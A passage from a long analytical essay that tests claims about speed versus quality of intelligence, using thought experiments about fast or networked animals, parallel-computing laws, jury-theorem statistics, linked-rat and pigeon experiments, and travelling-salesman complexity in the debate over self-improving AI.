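He then extended the argument to dogs, not very seriously. He imagined training twenty poodles for a few months to respond to coloured lights by pushing with one paw or another. Their brains would then be copied into an enormous computer, where the poodles would run back and forth along a simulated tape and carry out the simple instructions written on it. Bored poodles would make mistakes, so the system would use the majority's answer and give a simulated electric shock to any poodle that disagreed. If the instructions described the brain of a human genius, the simulated poodles together would perform feats of genius.

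Voting greatly reduces the errors caused by bored poodles. If each of twenty poodles pushes the wrong paw 5 percent of the time, independently of the rest, at least half of them will be wrong together only about once in 90 million steps. But twenty probably aren't enough. In the last section's estimate, the brain needed 10¹⁵ additions to recognise one picture. Even if each addition took only one step, the poodles would make about 11 million errors as a group.

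It would also be very slow. If a poodle could do one addition per second at normal speed, then running 10,000 times faster it would still need about 3,200 years to do what a person does in half a second. "Fast enough" in the argument therefore means faster than anyone has in mind when they talk about a fast dog or chicken. But Bostrom was asking what is possible in principle, so he could assume a higher speed.

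The more basic objection is that the poodles wouldn't be the intelligent ones. Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is a property of the program, whether a person, a dog, a robot or a computer carries out the steps. He accused Bostrom of making the same mistake as the philosopher John Searle. In Searle's "Chinese room", a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Searle concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding, since the man still doesn't understand Chinese. His opponents say we should ask about the whole system instead of the man. Sandberg agreed with them, and pointed out that single neurons aren't intelligent either.

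The intelligence depends on the program. Chickens running the same program as the poodles would give the same answers, but the genius would disappear if the poodles ran a program for adding up shopping bills instead. A poodle's own opinions affect the result only by causing errors.

Hal Finney (1997), a programmer on the same list, made this point too. He wrote that fast dogs could create a superintelligence but would not be one. He added that Bostrom had assumed the hardest part. Anyone who already has a superintelligent program can run it on a computer and doesn't need the dogs. The interesting question is how hard the program is to write.

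In his reply, Bostrom (1997) agreed that only the whole system would be superintelligent and called his original message "rather silly". But he had a better argument about the difficulty of the program. Suppose an ordinary person who knows some basic programming has an arbitrarily powerful computer with cameras, microphones and robot arms. Bostrom suggested that we could teach this person in less than a week how to program the computer to become superintelligent.

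His reason was that a very simple program might be enough on a sufficiently powerful computer. For example, someone who knew enough about the Earth of four billion years ago might simulate evolution until something as intelligent as a human genius appeared. He thought a smart person might discover such a program in a few months, or even an afternoon, but that it would be so inefficient as to be practically useless.

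This is a much stronger argument for hardware than the poodles. If it's right, enough computing power can make up for almost any lack of cleverness in the program. But the program still has to do the right kind of search. Evolution preserves successes in genes, copies them with changes, and eliminates the failures. A single chicken that lives for a million years does none of this, because its genes stay the same. A simulated flock that bred for a million years might well produce smarter birds, and at 10,000 times normal speed that would take a century. Those birds would have different brains, so they would be closer to Vinge's rewired dog than to his fast one.

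Finney had asked about a simpler case, a person whose thinking speeds up a million-fold and who relies on their own powers of reasoning. Bostrom answered that this person would be a superintelligence, as long as they had enough motivation and had learned the right algorithm. He set aside the problem of the senses, which he thought would probably drive the person mad within a second, which would feel like more than eleven days. But learning the algorithm changes what the person knows, so Bostrom's answer doesn't show what speed would do for someone who hadn't learned it.

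### Unlimited time on hard puzzles

Finney doubted that the extra speed would do much. In an earlier debate, he had argued that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, no matter how long or hard they thought. He proposed a small test in which an average person would get unlimited time to solve hard problems from the tests used by Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, though his main concern was that they might cheat.

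A simple formula shows what is at stake. Suppose that the chance of solving a problem within time t is

P(t) = c × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where τ sets how quickly the person gets through their ideas, and c is the chance that they would ever solve it. If c is 40 percent and τ is two minutes, they have a 25 percent chance after two minutes and nearly 40 percent after ten. Thinking 10,000 times faster makes τ 10,000 times smaller, so they reach 40 percent almost at once, but they never get past it. In Sandberg's terms, speed changes τ and leaves c alone. Finney's view is that for an average person and general relativity, c is zero.

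Psychologists have long used a similar idea. Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2018) explain in *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off When Dealing With Not Reached Items* that Louis Thurstone defined a person's ability as the difficulty at which they would have an even chance of completing a task given unlimited time. Tijmstra and Bolsinova expect people to do better as they slow down, until extra time adds little.

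The closest thing to Finney's test is an experiment in Gonthier's *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (2023). He gave 295 French students 18 problems from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, each of which involves choosing which of eight figures completes a pattern. He randomly assigned each student 10 minutes, 20 minutes or unlimited time.

The students with unlimited time scored 0.35 standard deviations higher than those with 20 minutes and 0.59 higher than those with 10. But hardly anyone in the 20-minute group ran out of time, and on average they finished with half of it left. They also did worse than the unlimited group when they had spent just as long on a problem. The time limit seems to have made them think less well, for example by making them less careful. So a good part of the benefit came from removing the pressure, and someone with a faster brain wouldn't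 necessarily feel less of it.

Students without a time limit still got only about 33 percent of the hard problems in the last third of the test right, when guessing would get 12.5 percent. This doesn't show how many they could have solved eventually, because they didn't try for very long. They took 12 minutes on average for the whole test, and the slowest took 30, whereas Finney's average person would have to keep going for weeks. They also spent less time on the last few problems than on the ones before, which Gonthier interprets as giving up.

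Removing a time limit mostly doesn't help slower people catch up, which suggests that good reasoners aren't mainly fast reasoners. Gonthier reports that in earlier studies, time limits did little to change how people ranked, and in his own experiment they didn't significantly change the gap in accuracy between stronger and weaker students. The stronger students took longer over the hard problems when they were free to. Part of their skill may be recognizing that a problem deserves more time and being able to use that time.

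Speed has some connection with reasoning. In *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed*, Borter, Schlegel and Troche (2023) measured how quickly 200 people pressed a key when a plus sign appeared in one, two or four boxes. People with faster reactions did better on a timed reasoning test, with a correlation of about 0.42. When the researchers used a statistical model to remove the effect of the time limit, the correlation weakened only slightly. The remaining correlation came entirely from how much people slowed down when there were more boxes to choose from, and their basic reaction speed was no longer related to how well they reasoned.

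This agrees with older research. *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance* describes extensive studies up to the mid-twentieth century, which found that solving problems quickly and solving difficult problems seem to be different abilities.

This evidence gives Sandberg's distinction some support, at least among humans. But comparing a fast student with a slow one isn't the same as speeding up one student, and none of the experiments gave anybody thousands of times as long to think. We can't infer from them whether an average person would discover relativity in 10,000 years.

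### One very old human

In the LessWrong thread, the commenter who had written about chickens said that 100 people were not going to take over the world. Someone countered that one 10,000-year-old human might be able to. A person running at 10,000 times normal speed could reach that age in a year.

I. J. Good's and Vinge's kind of worry about fast machines doesn't need the machine to have any thoughts that a person couldn't have. 

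The statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes, imagined machines that design better machines. People already do this, and Vinge's prisoner escapes by ordinary human cunning. A very old human could master one subject after another, follow a thousand ideas that lead nowhere, and notice connections that nobody with a normal lifespan would have time to find.

Suppose that someone has a one in 10,000 chance each day of having the idea that solves a problem. Their chance of having it within a year is less than 4 percent. Over 10,000 days, which take one calendar day at 10,000 times normal speed, it is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63 percent, so a problem that looked out of reach may only need more time. But if the daily chance is zero, more time doesn't help, and if the chance is one in a million per year, 10,000 years raise it to only about 1 percent. Finney and the defender of the old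 human may simply disagree about how small this chance is.

The calculation also assumes that the chance stays the same from day to day. It should rise for someone who learns from failed attempts, but it soon falls to zero for someone who keeps having the same ideas, in which case the formula with a ceiling applies.

History gives some reason to think that minds like ours can achieve a great deal. In the 1998 discussion, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years, although brains ran no faster. He was objecting to the idea that faster processors bring faster progress, and he added that computers had become much faster over the previous century without much effect on growth. Finney replied that computers might not yet have been powerful enough to make a difference. But Hanson's example also shows how much human brains can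 achieve when they keep their results and build on them. A single fast person could keep notes too, but without colleagues to point out a mistake, they might hold on to it for centuries.

Extra speed can give a mind new abilities if the mind is able to take every step the solution needs, even if it rarely takes the right one. It must also keep what it finds, in memory or on paper, tell a promising result from a bad one, and go on trying new things instead of giving up or repeating itself. A person working on a mathematical proof can often do all of this. A dog can do some of it for problems such as opening a gate, so a fast dog might open some gates that an ordinary dog wouldn't have time to work out. But a dog seems unable even to start on physics, since it has no way to state the problem.

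### Waiting for the world

Even a person who meets all these conditions may need facts they can't get by thinking. Another commenter in the LessWrong thread pointed out that if you have to wait for the results of experiments, thinking faster only shortens the gaps between experiments.

Take a project with 10 days of thinking and 90 days of waiting for cells to grow. At 10,000 times normal speed, the thinking takes 86 seconds and the cells still take 90 days, so the whole project goes only 1.11 times as fast. The same formula as for Amdahl's law gives the gain for other kinds of work:

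| Share of the time spent waiting | Gain from thinking 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 1.11 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times |
| 10 percent | 10 times |
| 1 percent | 99 times |
| None | 10,000 times |

These figures hold only if the fast researcher runs the same experiments as a slow one. But that researcher would have about 2,500 years of their own time to think while the cells grew. They could reanalyze all the published data, or find a single experiment to settle a question on which a slower researcher would run ten. If that cut the waiting from 90 days to 9, the project would go about 11 times as fast. They would still have to wait for some results, because they would need experiments to check their conclusions.

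Using a discovery takes time too. Hanson argued in the same 1998 discussion that people have always had many more ideas than they could put into practice, and that how fast society can absorb changes has long been one of the limits on growth. A faster thinker would produce more ideas, but people would still have to build the factories needed to use them.

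## Ten thousand chickens wired together

The LessWrong commenter who doubted that a fast chicken would be a superhuman intelligence also doubted that 10,000 chickens would be one, even if their brains could be wired together. Computer designers had already argued for decades about whether many weak processors could replace a few strong ones, and chickens came up in that argument too.

### Two oxen or 1,024 chickens

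The American engineer Seymour Cray designed many of the fastest computers of the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. He reportedly asked which you would rather use to plough a field: "Two strong oxen or 1024 chickens?" The oxen stand for a few very fast processors, and the chickens for many slow ones.

The evidence that Cray said it is poor. Today in Science History's *Seymour R. Cray Quotes* lists the line only as "Attributed", because its editor found it in several books but none gave a source. Eugene Miya, who worked at NASA, kept a list of Cray's sayings for internet newsgroups about parallel computers and supercomputers. The line is missing from the list in Miya's *What IS a super?* (1997), posted the year after Cray died. The 2008 posting includes it under Cray's name without a source, after a warning that some of the sayings are apocryphal.

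Cray's preference for strong processors is easier to document. His colleague Breckenridge (1996), in *A Tribute to Seymour Cray*, describes a four-processor computer that Cray began to design in 1968, when he realised that he couldn't reach his goals with a faster clock alone. In 1972 he shelved it, mainly because he thought the software was too hard for the industry, and went back to a single-processor design, which became the Cray-1. That machine got much of its speed by applying one instruction to a whole row of numbers.

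Computers with many small processors eventually outperformed those with a few powerful ones. Bell (2014) recounts in *Supercomputers* that in 1985 Alan Karp offered $100 to the first person to show, within ten years, a speed-up of at least 200 on a general-purpose parallel computer doing scientific work. In 1987, a team at Sandia, an American government laboratory, reached speed-ups of 400 to 600 with 1,024 small computers working together. By 1993, another machine with 1,024 processors was doing 60 billion calculations a second on a standard test, while a 16-processor machine from Cray's old company peaked at 16 billion.

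In June 2026, TOP500 (2026), which ranks supercomputers, put the Chinese machine LineShine first, with 2.198 billion billion calculations a second. It has 13,789,440 processor cores running at 1.55 billion ticks a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026). Cray's last machine, the Cray-4, ran at a billion ticks a second in 1994. Nearly all the progress since then has come from doing more calculations at once, both by using more cores and by having each core do more per tick. Each LineShine core completes about 100 calculations per tick.

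The individual microprocessors were very powerful. A post that McCalpin quoted in *ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS* (1989) claimed that the best ones already beat supercomputers at calculations on one number at a time. Programmers still had to learn new methods and write completely new software, which took more than a decade by Bell's account. Cray was impressed enough with the microprocessors that he started a company in 1996 to build fast machines out of them.

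This history counts against Cray's joke, but it is only weak evidence that wiring the LessWrong chickens together would make them smarter. The parallel machines succeeded at jobs that people already knew how to divide, and people wrote the programs that divided them.

### Faster jobs and bigger jobs

Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, made the argument behind Amdahl's law in 1967 to defend the single fast processor. By his formula in the first section, a job that is 95 percent divisible always runs less than 20 times as fast, even with a million workers.

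By the same formula, a speed-up of 500 on Sandia's 1,024 computers is possible only if the part that can't be divided is about 0.1% of the job. Such a small share is less unusual than it seems because, as John Gustafson, who was on the team, pointed out, people with bigger computers usually run bigger problems. A weather forecaster, for example, divides the atmosphere into smaller boxes. The extra work divides well, while the part that doesn't, such as loading the program, stays about the same and so becomes a smaller share of the job.

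Suppose a machine with 10,000 processors runs for an hour and spends 3 minutes on the part of the job that can't be divided among them. A single processor would need those 3 minutes plus 57 × 10,000 minutes, or about 396 days, so the speed-up is about 9,500. In general, if s is the share of the parallel machine's time spent on the undivided part, Gustafson's law gives N processors a speed-up of s + (1 − s) × N.

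| Workers | Same job, 95 percent divisible (Amdahl) | Job grows, 5 percent of the time undivided (Gustafson) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 19.96 | 9,500 |

The two laws are consistent. In the second column of figures, the job for 10,000 workers is so large that 99.9995 percent of it can be divided, and putting that share into Amdahl's formula gives the same 9,500.

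Ten thousand chickens could search 10,000 farmyards for grain in the time one chicken takes to search one. The total job is much bigger, but it is no harder for any one chicken. Even supercomputers spend a lot of their time running separate jobs in parallel like this. Bell notes that if a problem can use only 10,000 processors, a machine with 100,000 can still run ten such problems at once. He also warns that nearly every program reaches a point where adding processors can make it slower.

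### Separate attempts

A participant in the LessWrong thread named three ways to combine minds. They could all work on the same problem separately, form a team of specialists, or grow into one large brain with its different parts interleaved. The participant expected all three methods to lose some of the benefit of the extra hardware.

Separate attempts are the easiest to calculate. If each attempt has a chance q of solving the problem, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

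1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent with 1,000 attempts and 99.995 percent with 10,000. If q is zero, the chance is zero for any n. The same formula applied to the very old human in the last section, where n was the number of days rather than minds.

The participant worried that this method wastes effort. If 10,000 chickens each peck one random combination into a four-digit lock, which has 10,000 possible combinations, they fail to open it about 37 percent of the time because many of them try the same ones. If somebody gave each chicken a different combination, they would succeed every time.

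The lock also checks each attempt, which the formula leaves out. It opens only for the right combination. A verifier is anything that can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and without a good one the extra attempts may be useless. Of the 10,000 attempts with a one in a thousand chance each, on average ten are right and 9,990 are wrong. If the verifier accepts every right answer but also 1 percent of the wrong ones, it will pass about 110 answers, and only about one in eleven of them will be right. More attempts would produce more right answers, but wouldn't raise the share of accepted answers that are right.

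### Voting

Sometimes nobody can check the answers, and the best that a group can do is vote. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this helps. Suppose that an odd number n of voters choose between two answers, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

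where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. This is Condorcet's jury theorem. If p is above one half, a larger jury is more reliable, and its reliability approaches certainty as the jury grows.

With 101 voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time, because the more common answer wins whether or not it is true. With 10,001 voters, each needs to be right only 51 percent of the time for the majority to be right about 98 percent of the time.

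Majority voting is the best mathematical case for a crowd of chickens. If each chicken could tell slightly better than chance which of two boxes held grain, a majority vote of 10,001 chickens would almost always be right. But the flock can only choose between answers that somebody has already given it. If a question means nothing to a chicken, each vote is a guess, and a flock of any size does no better than a coin toss.

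### Copies make the same mistakes

Both calculations assume independence, which is a very bad assumption for copies. Exact copies of one brain that receive the same input and follow the same rules will give the same answer. Ten thousand attempts are then no more likely to succeed than one, and 101 voters who are each right 60 percent of the time are still right only 60 percent of the time as a group.

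Real copies might differ a little, because of random noise or different starting points. This may not help much, depending on how a chicken's successes are spread across problems. Suppose that a chicken solves one problem in a thousand on average. If it has a one in a thousand chance at every problem, then 10,000 copies will solve nearly all of them. But if it always solves the same one problem in a thousand and only that one, 10,000 copies will also solve one in a thousand. One chicken's average score is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart we would have to give it the same problems many times.

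The same thing happens to juries. Suppose that 70 percent of questions are straightforward, so each voter is right 75 percent of the time, and the other 30 percent are misleading, so each is right 25 percent of the time. Each voter is right 60 percent of the time overall. If voters had an independent 60 percent chance of being right on every question, a majority vote of 101 of them would be right 98 percent of the time. Here the majority gets nearly all of the straightforward questions right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong, so it is right about 70 percent of the time, and adding voters won't get it above that.

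There is also a simple formula for averaging numerical estimates. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ, then n members are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, averaging 10,000 estimates is about as good as averaging 10 independent ones. This covers only the errors that vary between members. A bias that they all share, like the anchoring in the earlier sampling example, doesn't average out at all.

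Some people in the LessWrong thread thought copies would have a big advantage because they would share goals and beliefs and could trust each other completely. They could well be right about the trust. But the shared beliefs that make copies easy to coordinate also make them unlikely to notice each other's mistakes, which is a concern for teams of AI agents too.

### One hundred days or one hundred people

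Participants in the thread disagreed about whether one person with 100 days would do better than 100 people with one day each. One expected the single person to win on most tasks. Another thought that running a mind 100 times faster isn't as good as having 100 people, since only one person is working on the problem.

A small model shows when each of them is right. Suppose a problem takes three insights, each building on the one before. Each person has a 5 percent chance of finding the next insight in a day's work, and nobody finds more than one in a day. For comparison, the table includes a problem that needs only one insight.

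| Who works on it | One insight | Three insights in order |
|---|---|---|
| One person for 100 days | 99.4 percent | 88 percent |
| 100 people for one day | 99.4 percent | 0 |
| 100 people for three days, separately | over 99.9 percent | 1.2 percent |
| 100 people for three days, sharing results every evening | over 99.9 percent | 98 percent |

If the problem needs only one insight, 100 people working for a day have the same chance of solving it as one person working for 100 days. If it needs three, the 100 people can't solve it in a day, because the depth of the problem is three days. If they share what they find, they have a better chance by the third evening than the single person has after 100 days, but without sharing they almost always fail.

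The model favours the crowd by assuming that people recognise a good idea as soon as a colleague mentions it, that their ideas are independent, and that talking takes no time. If everyone talked to each of the others for one minute a day, each person would spend about an hour and 40 minutes talking in a group of 100, and over 16 hours in a group of 1,000. Organisations avoid this with managers and written reports, but then an idea may take a long time to reach the one person who could use it.

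It also underestimates the crowd, because it treats everyone as equally good at every step. In a team of specialists, one member may be likely to find an insight that the others would almost never find. One participant in the thread imagined sending a dozen clones to study each interesting subject at universities and then having them discuss their findings. The clones would soon know different things, and together they would have the equivalent of a university education in most subjects, which no single person has time for.

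Joining minds may be most useful when it lets a group solve a problem that none of its members could solve alone. A group can do this if each step is possible for at least one member and the members can pass on their results. Chickens are poorly suited to it. They can learn different things, such as where to find food, but one chicken can't explain a half-finished idea to another. Wiring their brains together would help only if the second chicken's brain could use what came through the wire.

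### One interleaved brain

One participant suggested that growing one large brain might avoid the need to explain anything, but pointed out that it would still need internal scaffolding, which takes up room, and that signals would have further to travel. In an extreme case, a circuit one light year across would need at least half a year to combine information from both ends, even if every part worked instantly.

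A brain with 10,000 times the volume of a chicken's, and the same shape, would be about 21.5 times as wide. Unless its axons carried signals faster, a signal would take 21.5 times as long to cross it. This is a big delay, but it would hardly stop the brain from working, and the parts that needed to exchange a lot of information could sit close together.

Deciding what to connect is much harder. Running just one cable between every pair of 10,000 brains would take nearly 50 million cables, and each would have to end at particular neurons. Nobody knows which neurons to choose, or what a chicken's brain would do with the signals. The closest anyone has come to finding out is in experiments with rats.

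### Linked rat brains

Miguel Nicolelis's group at Duke University first linked two rats at a time. In *A Brain-to-Brain Interface for Real-Time Sharing of Sensorimotor Information* (2013), Pais-Vieira and colleagues recorded brain activity from a rat that could see which of two levers would give a reward. A computer turned this activity into electrical pulses in the brain of a second rat, which had no other clue. The second rat chose the correct lever up to about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing.

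The experiment showed that one rat's brain can use a signal from another's, but the link was very poor. A two-option message that arrives correctly 70 percent of the time carries only about 0.12 bits. If rats passed such a message along a chain, with the same accuracy at each link, it would be right 53 percent of the time after three links, barely better than guessing.

Two years later, in *Building an Organic Computing Device with Multiple Interconnected Brains* (2015), Pais-Vieira and colleagues connected the brains of up to four rats in what they called a Brainet. Each rat had electrodes in the part of the cortex that handles touch. A computer recorded and analysed the activity of neurons there and delivered pulses to the same area. In one task, the rats got water when their neurons responded to the pulses in synchrony. In others, the researchers used the rats' responses to classify patterns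 of pulses, process simple images, and store a touch signal by passing it from rat to rat.

They also tried weather forecasting. Different pulses stood for rising or falling temperature and air pressure, and the computer read the forecast from the rats' neurons. The linked rats predicted changes in the chance of rain with about 41 percent accuracy, well above chance. Pais-Vieira and colleagues reported that Brainets did as well as single rats or better across all the tasks.

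This is much less impressive than it sounds. The rats didn't know anything about weather, and the researchers had decided in advance what each pulse stood for and how to read the answer. A very short computer program could combine two signals about temperature and pressure far more reliably. An ordinary computer did all the decoding and transmission, so the Brainet's answers depended partly on the computer and the people who programmed it.

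The comparison with single rats is also weak evidence of new abilities. If four rats classify a pattern more reliably than one, the jury theorem might be enough to explain it, since combining several noisy responses cancels some of the noise. Pais-Vieira and colleagues didn't find a problem that four linked rats could understand but no ordinary rat could. Other neuroscientists were sceptical about the whole programme. After the 2013 experiment, Lee Miller of Northwestern University told *Nature* that the paper could pass for a poor Hollywood science fiction script, and that he couldn't see what the work was for.

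The experiment doesn't support the idea that connecting brains is enough to make them smarter. But it used only four rats, with crude electrodes and little time to learn, so it is a weak test of what better links might achieve.

### Pigeons that improve a route

Animals can also combine what they know without having their brains wired together. In *Cumulative Culture Can Emerge from Collective Intelligence in Animal Groups* (2017), Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro tested whether homing pigeons could improve a route over several generations.

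The researchers released a pigeon alone 12 times from the same place, several kilometres from its home loft, and tracked its route. Then they paired it with a pigeon that had never flown from there, and the two flew home together 12 times. They next replaced the first bird with another newcomer, and kept replacing the more experienced bird in this way until the chain had five generations. For comparison, other birds made the same total number of flights, either alone or with the same partner throughout.

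Sasaki and Biro measured efficiency by dividing the straight-line distance home by the distance the birds actually flew. The single birds and the fixed pairs improved at first and then settled into routes that still had detours. The chains with newcomers kept improving, and their last generations flew more efficient routes than either comparison group. Routes within a chain also resembled each other, which suggests that the birds were passing on route information.

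At most two birds flew at a time, as in the fixed pairs, so the extra improvement must have come from replacing the birds rather than from extra brains. A newcomer knows nothing about the old route, so its errors differ from its partner's, and the pair may cut out a detour that an experienced bird would have kept repeating. Adding a second experienced bird with the same habit wouldn't have helped.

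The birds may not need to understand what they are doing. In *Cumulative Route Improvements Spontaneously Emerge in Artificial Navigators*, Edwin Dalmaijer (2024) simulated simple agents that headed roughly for home, remembered routes and stayed close to each other. Their routes also improved over generations, although they couldn't judge whether a route was good or teach it. Newcomers tended to pull the pair towards home, which straightened the old route a little each time.

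The pigeons' problem suits this method well because two routes can be averaged into a sensible compromise, and a small change in the right direction makes a route slightly shorter. Most hard problems don't work like this. Two wrong proofs of a theorem, for example, can't be averaged into one that is closer to correct. And even a perfect chain of pigeons would only find the straight line home, a shorter route for a trip each pigeon could already make.

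### Whether the wiring could supply what the chickens lack

Ten thousand chickens wired together might be able to do something that no single chicken can. If each chicken has no chance of solving a problem, 10,000 chickens trying separately have no chance either, but this reasoning doesn't apply when they are connected. A brain can recognise a face, although none of its neurons can do so alone. Similarly, each of Bostrom's poodles only has to respond to coloured lights, but the system as a whole could run any program.

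The commenter's claim about 10,000 chickens is probably too strong if "some way to wire their brains together" allows any possible wiring. With the right connections, and signals that made each brain carry out one small step of a calculation, the flock could in principle do things that no single chicken can. But most of the intelligence would then be in the connections, and somebody would have to design them or find a learning process that could. A human brain gets its connections from evolution and years of experience, while those inside adult chicken brains are already arranged for a chicken's life.

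The commenter is very likely right if the wiring is simpler, such as links that let the chickens vote or share what they see. The flock would search more ground and make fewer random errors than any one bird, and it might remember more. It still wouldn't do physics, because no bird can take even the first step and the links only pass on what the chickens already think.

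## Route planning and chess: what faster search buys

Nobody can measure what 10,000 linked chickens would achieve, but people have spent decades measuring what computers gain from more hardware. Route planning and chess are useful tests because a program can tackle both by searching through possibilities, and the results are fairly easy to judge.

### One more city

In the travelling salesman problem, a salesman has to visit n cities and return home by the shortest route. The simplest method is to check every route, which works only for a handful of cities. The magazine Discover (1993) counted 120 orders for visiting 5 cities and more than 10⁶⁴ for 50, and estimated that a supercomputer would need 10⁴⁶ years to check them all. Many of these orders describe the same round trip with a different starting point or direction, so there are (n − 1)!/2 distinct tours, where (n − 1)! is the product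 of all the whole numbers up to n − 1. That is 12 tours for 5 cities and about 3 × 10⁶² for 50. Each new city multiplies the number by about n, so if a computer can check every tour of 20 cities, 10,000 times the hardware can do the same for 23.

Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much better exact method in 1962. If the best route through some group of cities ends by going from York to Leeds, the part that ends at York must be the shortest route through its cities that finishes there, so the computer can discard longer ones. It finds the best route for every small group of cities and every possible last city, then uses these routes to find the best ones for larger groups. For n cities, there are about 2ⁿ groups, with up to n choices for the last city and n for the one before, so the method takes about n² × 2ⁿ steps.

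Each new city slightly more than doubles the work. Doubling the hardware therefore adds at most one city, and 10,000 times the hardware adds at most 13, because 2¹³ is 8,192 and 2¹⁴ is 16,384. Starting from 20 cities, the n² factor in the running time reduces that gain to 11.

A participant in the LessWrong thread used this kind of calculation to argue that, in the worst case, doubling an AI's hardware would let it plan a route through 1,001 cities instead of 1,000. But the Held-Karp method would need about 10³⁰⁷ steps to plan the 1,000-city route. Even LineShine, the supercomputer from the last section, could plan a route through only 73 cities in a year, assuming each step took one calculation and it never ran out of memory.

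### Naam's version

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, used a similar argument against the idea of an AI that rapidly redesigns itself. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, quotes two of Naam's blog posts in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam points out that simulating chemistry is still hard, although a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s. If designing intelligence is like simulating chemistry, each improvement will be harder to make than the one before.

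In his example, the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. He says an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. The figure seems to come from √2, or 1.41, which is about 70 percent of 2. But this can't be right, because the team, with an intelligence of 1, built an AI with an intelligence of 2, which is a difficulty of 4. An AI twice as capable as the team should manage a difficulty of 8 and build a successor with an intelligence of √8, or about 2.83.

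In the second post, Naam assumes that a mind with an intelligence of 1 can build one with an intelligence of 2. Each mind of intelligence I then builds one of intelligence 2√I, so successive generations have intelligences of 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67, 3.83 and so on, never passing 4. On this assumption, Naam is right that there is no runaway growth.

He notes that the model leaves out the general growth in hardware. Suppose the AI gets h times as much hardware and can do h times as much design work with it. Each mind then builds one of intelligence 2√(hI), and the ceiling, where the AI stops improving, rises from 4 to 4h. Doubling the hardware therefore doubles the ceiling, even if difficulty rises as steeply as Naam assumes. Branwen similarly argues that an AI facing diminishing returns could simply get more computers.

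### Worst cases and ordinary maps

Branwen breaks the sceptics' argument into steps and thinks each one is doubtful or false. The sceptics argue that most tasks that need intelligence belong to classes of very hard problems, which nobody can solve except at small sizes. They conclude that even the best mind can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, which brings only slightly larger rewards, and that these rewards have only small long-term effects.

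The Held-Karp formula covers the hardest maps, and most maps are easier. Records of the problem kept by mathematicians at the University of Waterloo list solutions for 49 cities in 1954, 2,392 in 1987 and 85,900 in 2006.

Researchers got this far by proving that they could ignore nearly all the tours. They first relax the rules, for example by allowing a tour to use half of one road and half of another. The shortest relaxed tour can't be longer than the shortest real one, so it gives a lower bound. If they find a real tour of that length, it must be the shortest. Otherwise, they add rules that every real tour obeys and the relaxed one breaks, which raises the bound. They can also split the problem into tours that use a certain road and tours that don't, and discard either group if its lower bound is longer than a tour they already have.

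Branwen's example of 85,900 cities is accurate. The "cities" were points in a computer chip application from Bell Laboratories, and a program called Concorde found the shortest tour in 2005 and 2006 (University of Waterloo, *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*). It used about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines (University of Waterloo, *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900*). That is about 10¹⁹ ticks of a processor's clock, and LineShine does that many calculations in five seconds. The number of steps in the Held-Karp method would have more than 25,000 digits. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2008) explain that a proof of this size can't be checked by hand, as the 1954 proof could, so they had to certify the result in other ways.

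The time needed to find an exact solution still rises quickly with the number of stops. The University of Waterloo reports that a tour of 24,727 British pubs took 0.8 years of computing, while a tour of 49,603 American historic sites, about twice as many stops, took 178.9 years, or 224 times as long. If each added stop multiplied the computing time by the same factor between those sizes, each doubling of the hardware would add about 3,200 stops instead of one. This estimate is very rough, because difficulty depends on how the stops are arranged as well as how many there are. In an older set of University of Waterloo timings, the Concorde program solved one problem with 2,392 cities in two minutes but took 129 days to solve another with only 2,103.

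### Almost the shortest route

A nearly perfect route is good enough for a delivery company, and it takes far less computation to find than the shortest possible one. In 2002, a program that repeatedly swaps a few links in a route for shorter ones worked on a problem with 19,402 points. After just under four days on one desktop processor, it came within 0.05 percent of the lower bound on the route's length, according to the log in the University of Waterloo's *FNC19402*. The later improvements in the log shorten the route by less than 0.03 percent.

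Branwen's larger example is a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length. The figure is right, but the 2007 date belongs to the lower bound, which Concorde produced that year. A tour from December 2003 was already within 0.076 percent of the bound known then, according to the University of Waterloo's *World Tour*. The university's records show that tours got within 0.05 percent of the 2007 bound by November 2008. Nearly 12 years later, the best tour was only about 0.002 percent shorter.

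*Traveling Salesman Problem* describes a method proven to find, even on the worst maps, a tour at most 50 percent longer than the shortest. That limit is a thousand times the error that programs make on real maps. It was the best such guarantee for decades, and researchers have since improved it only very slightly.

Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors, such as how long each step takes. Two minds may face the same growth in difficulty while one works thousands of times faster. That speed helps little if each extra city doubles the work, but if the work grows only with the square of the problem's size, 10,000 times the hardware can handle a problem 100 times larger in the same time.

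The sceptics are still right that blind search gains almost nothing from extra hardware on problems like this, and that no known method avoids steep growth on the hardest maps. The route planners' success also supports the commenter who wrote about chickens and stressed heuristics, since LineShine with a poor method would be far slower than 20-year-old processors with a good one. But none of this rules out a mind much better than ours. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says in a passage Branwen quotes, machines would only need imperfect heuristics that are better than our imperfect ones.

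### Search depth and chess ratings

Branwen also argues that small advantages can have large effects, and uses chess as an example. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. Someone who is d points ahead can expect to score

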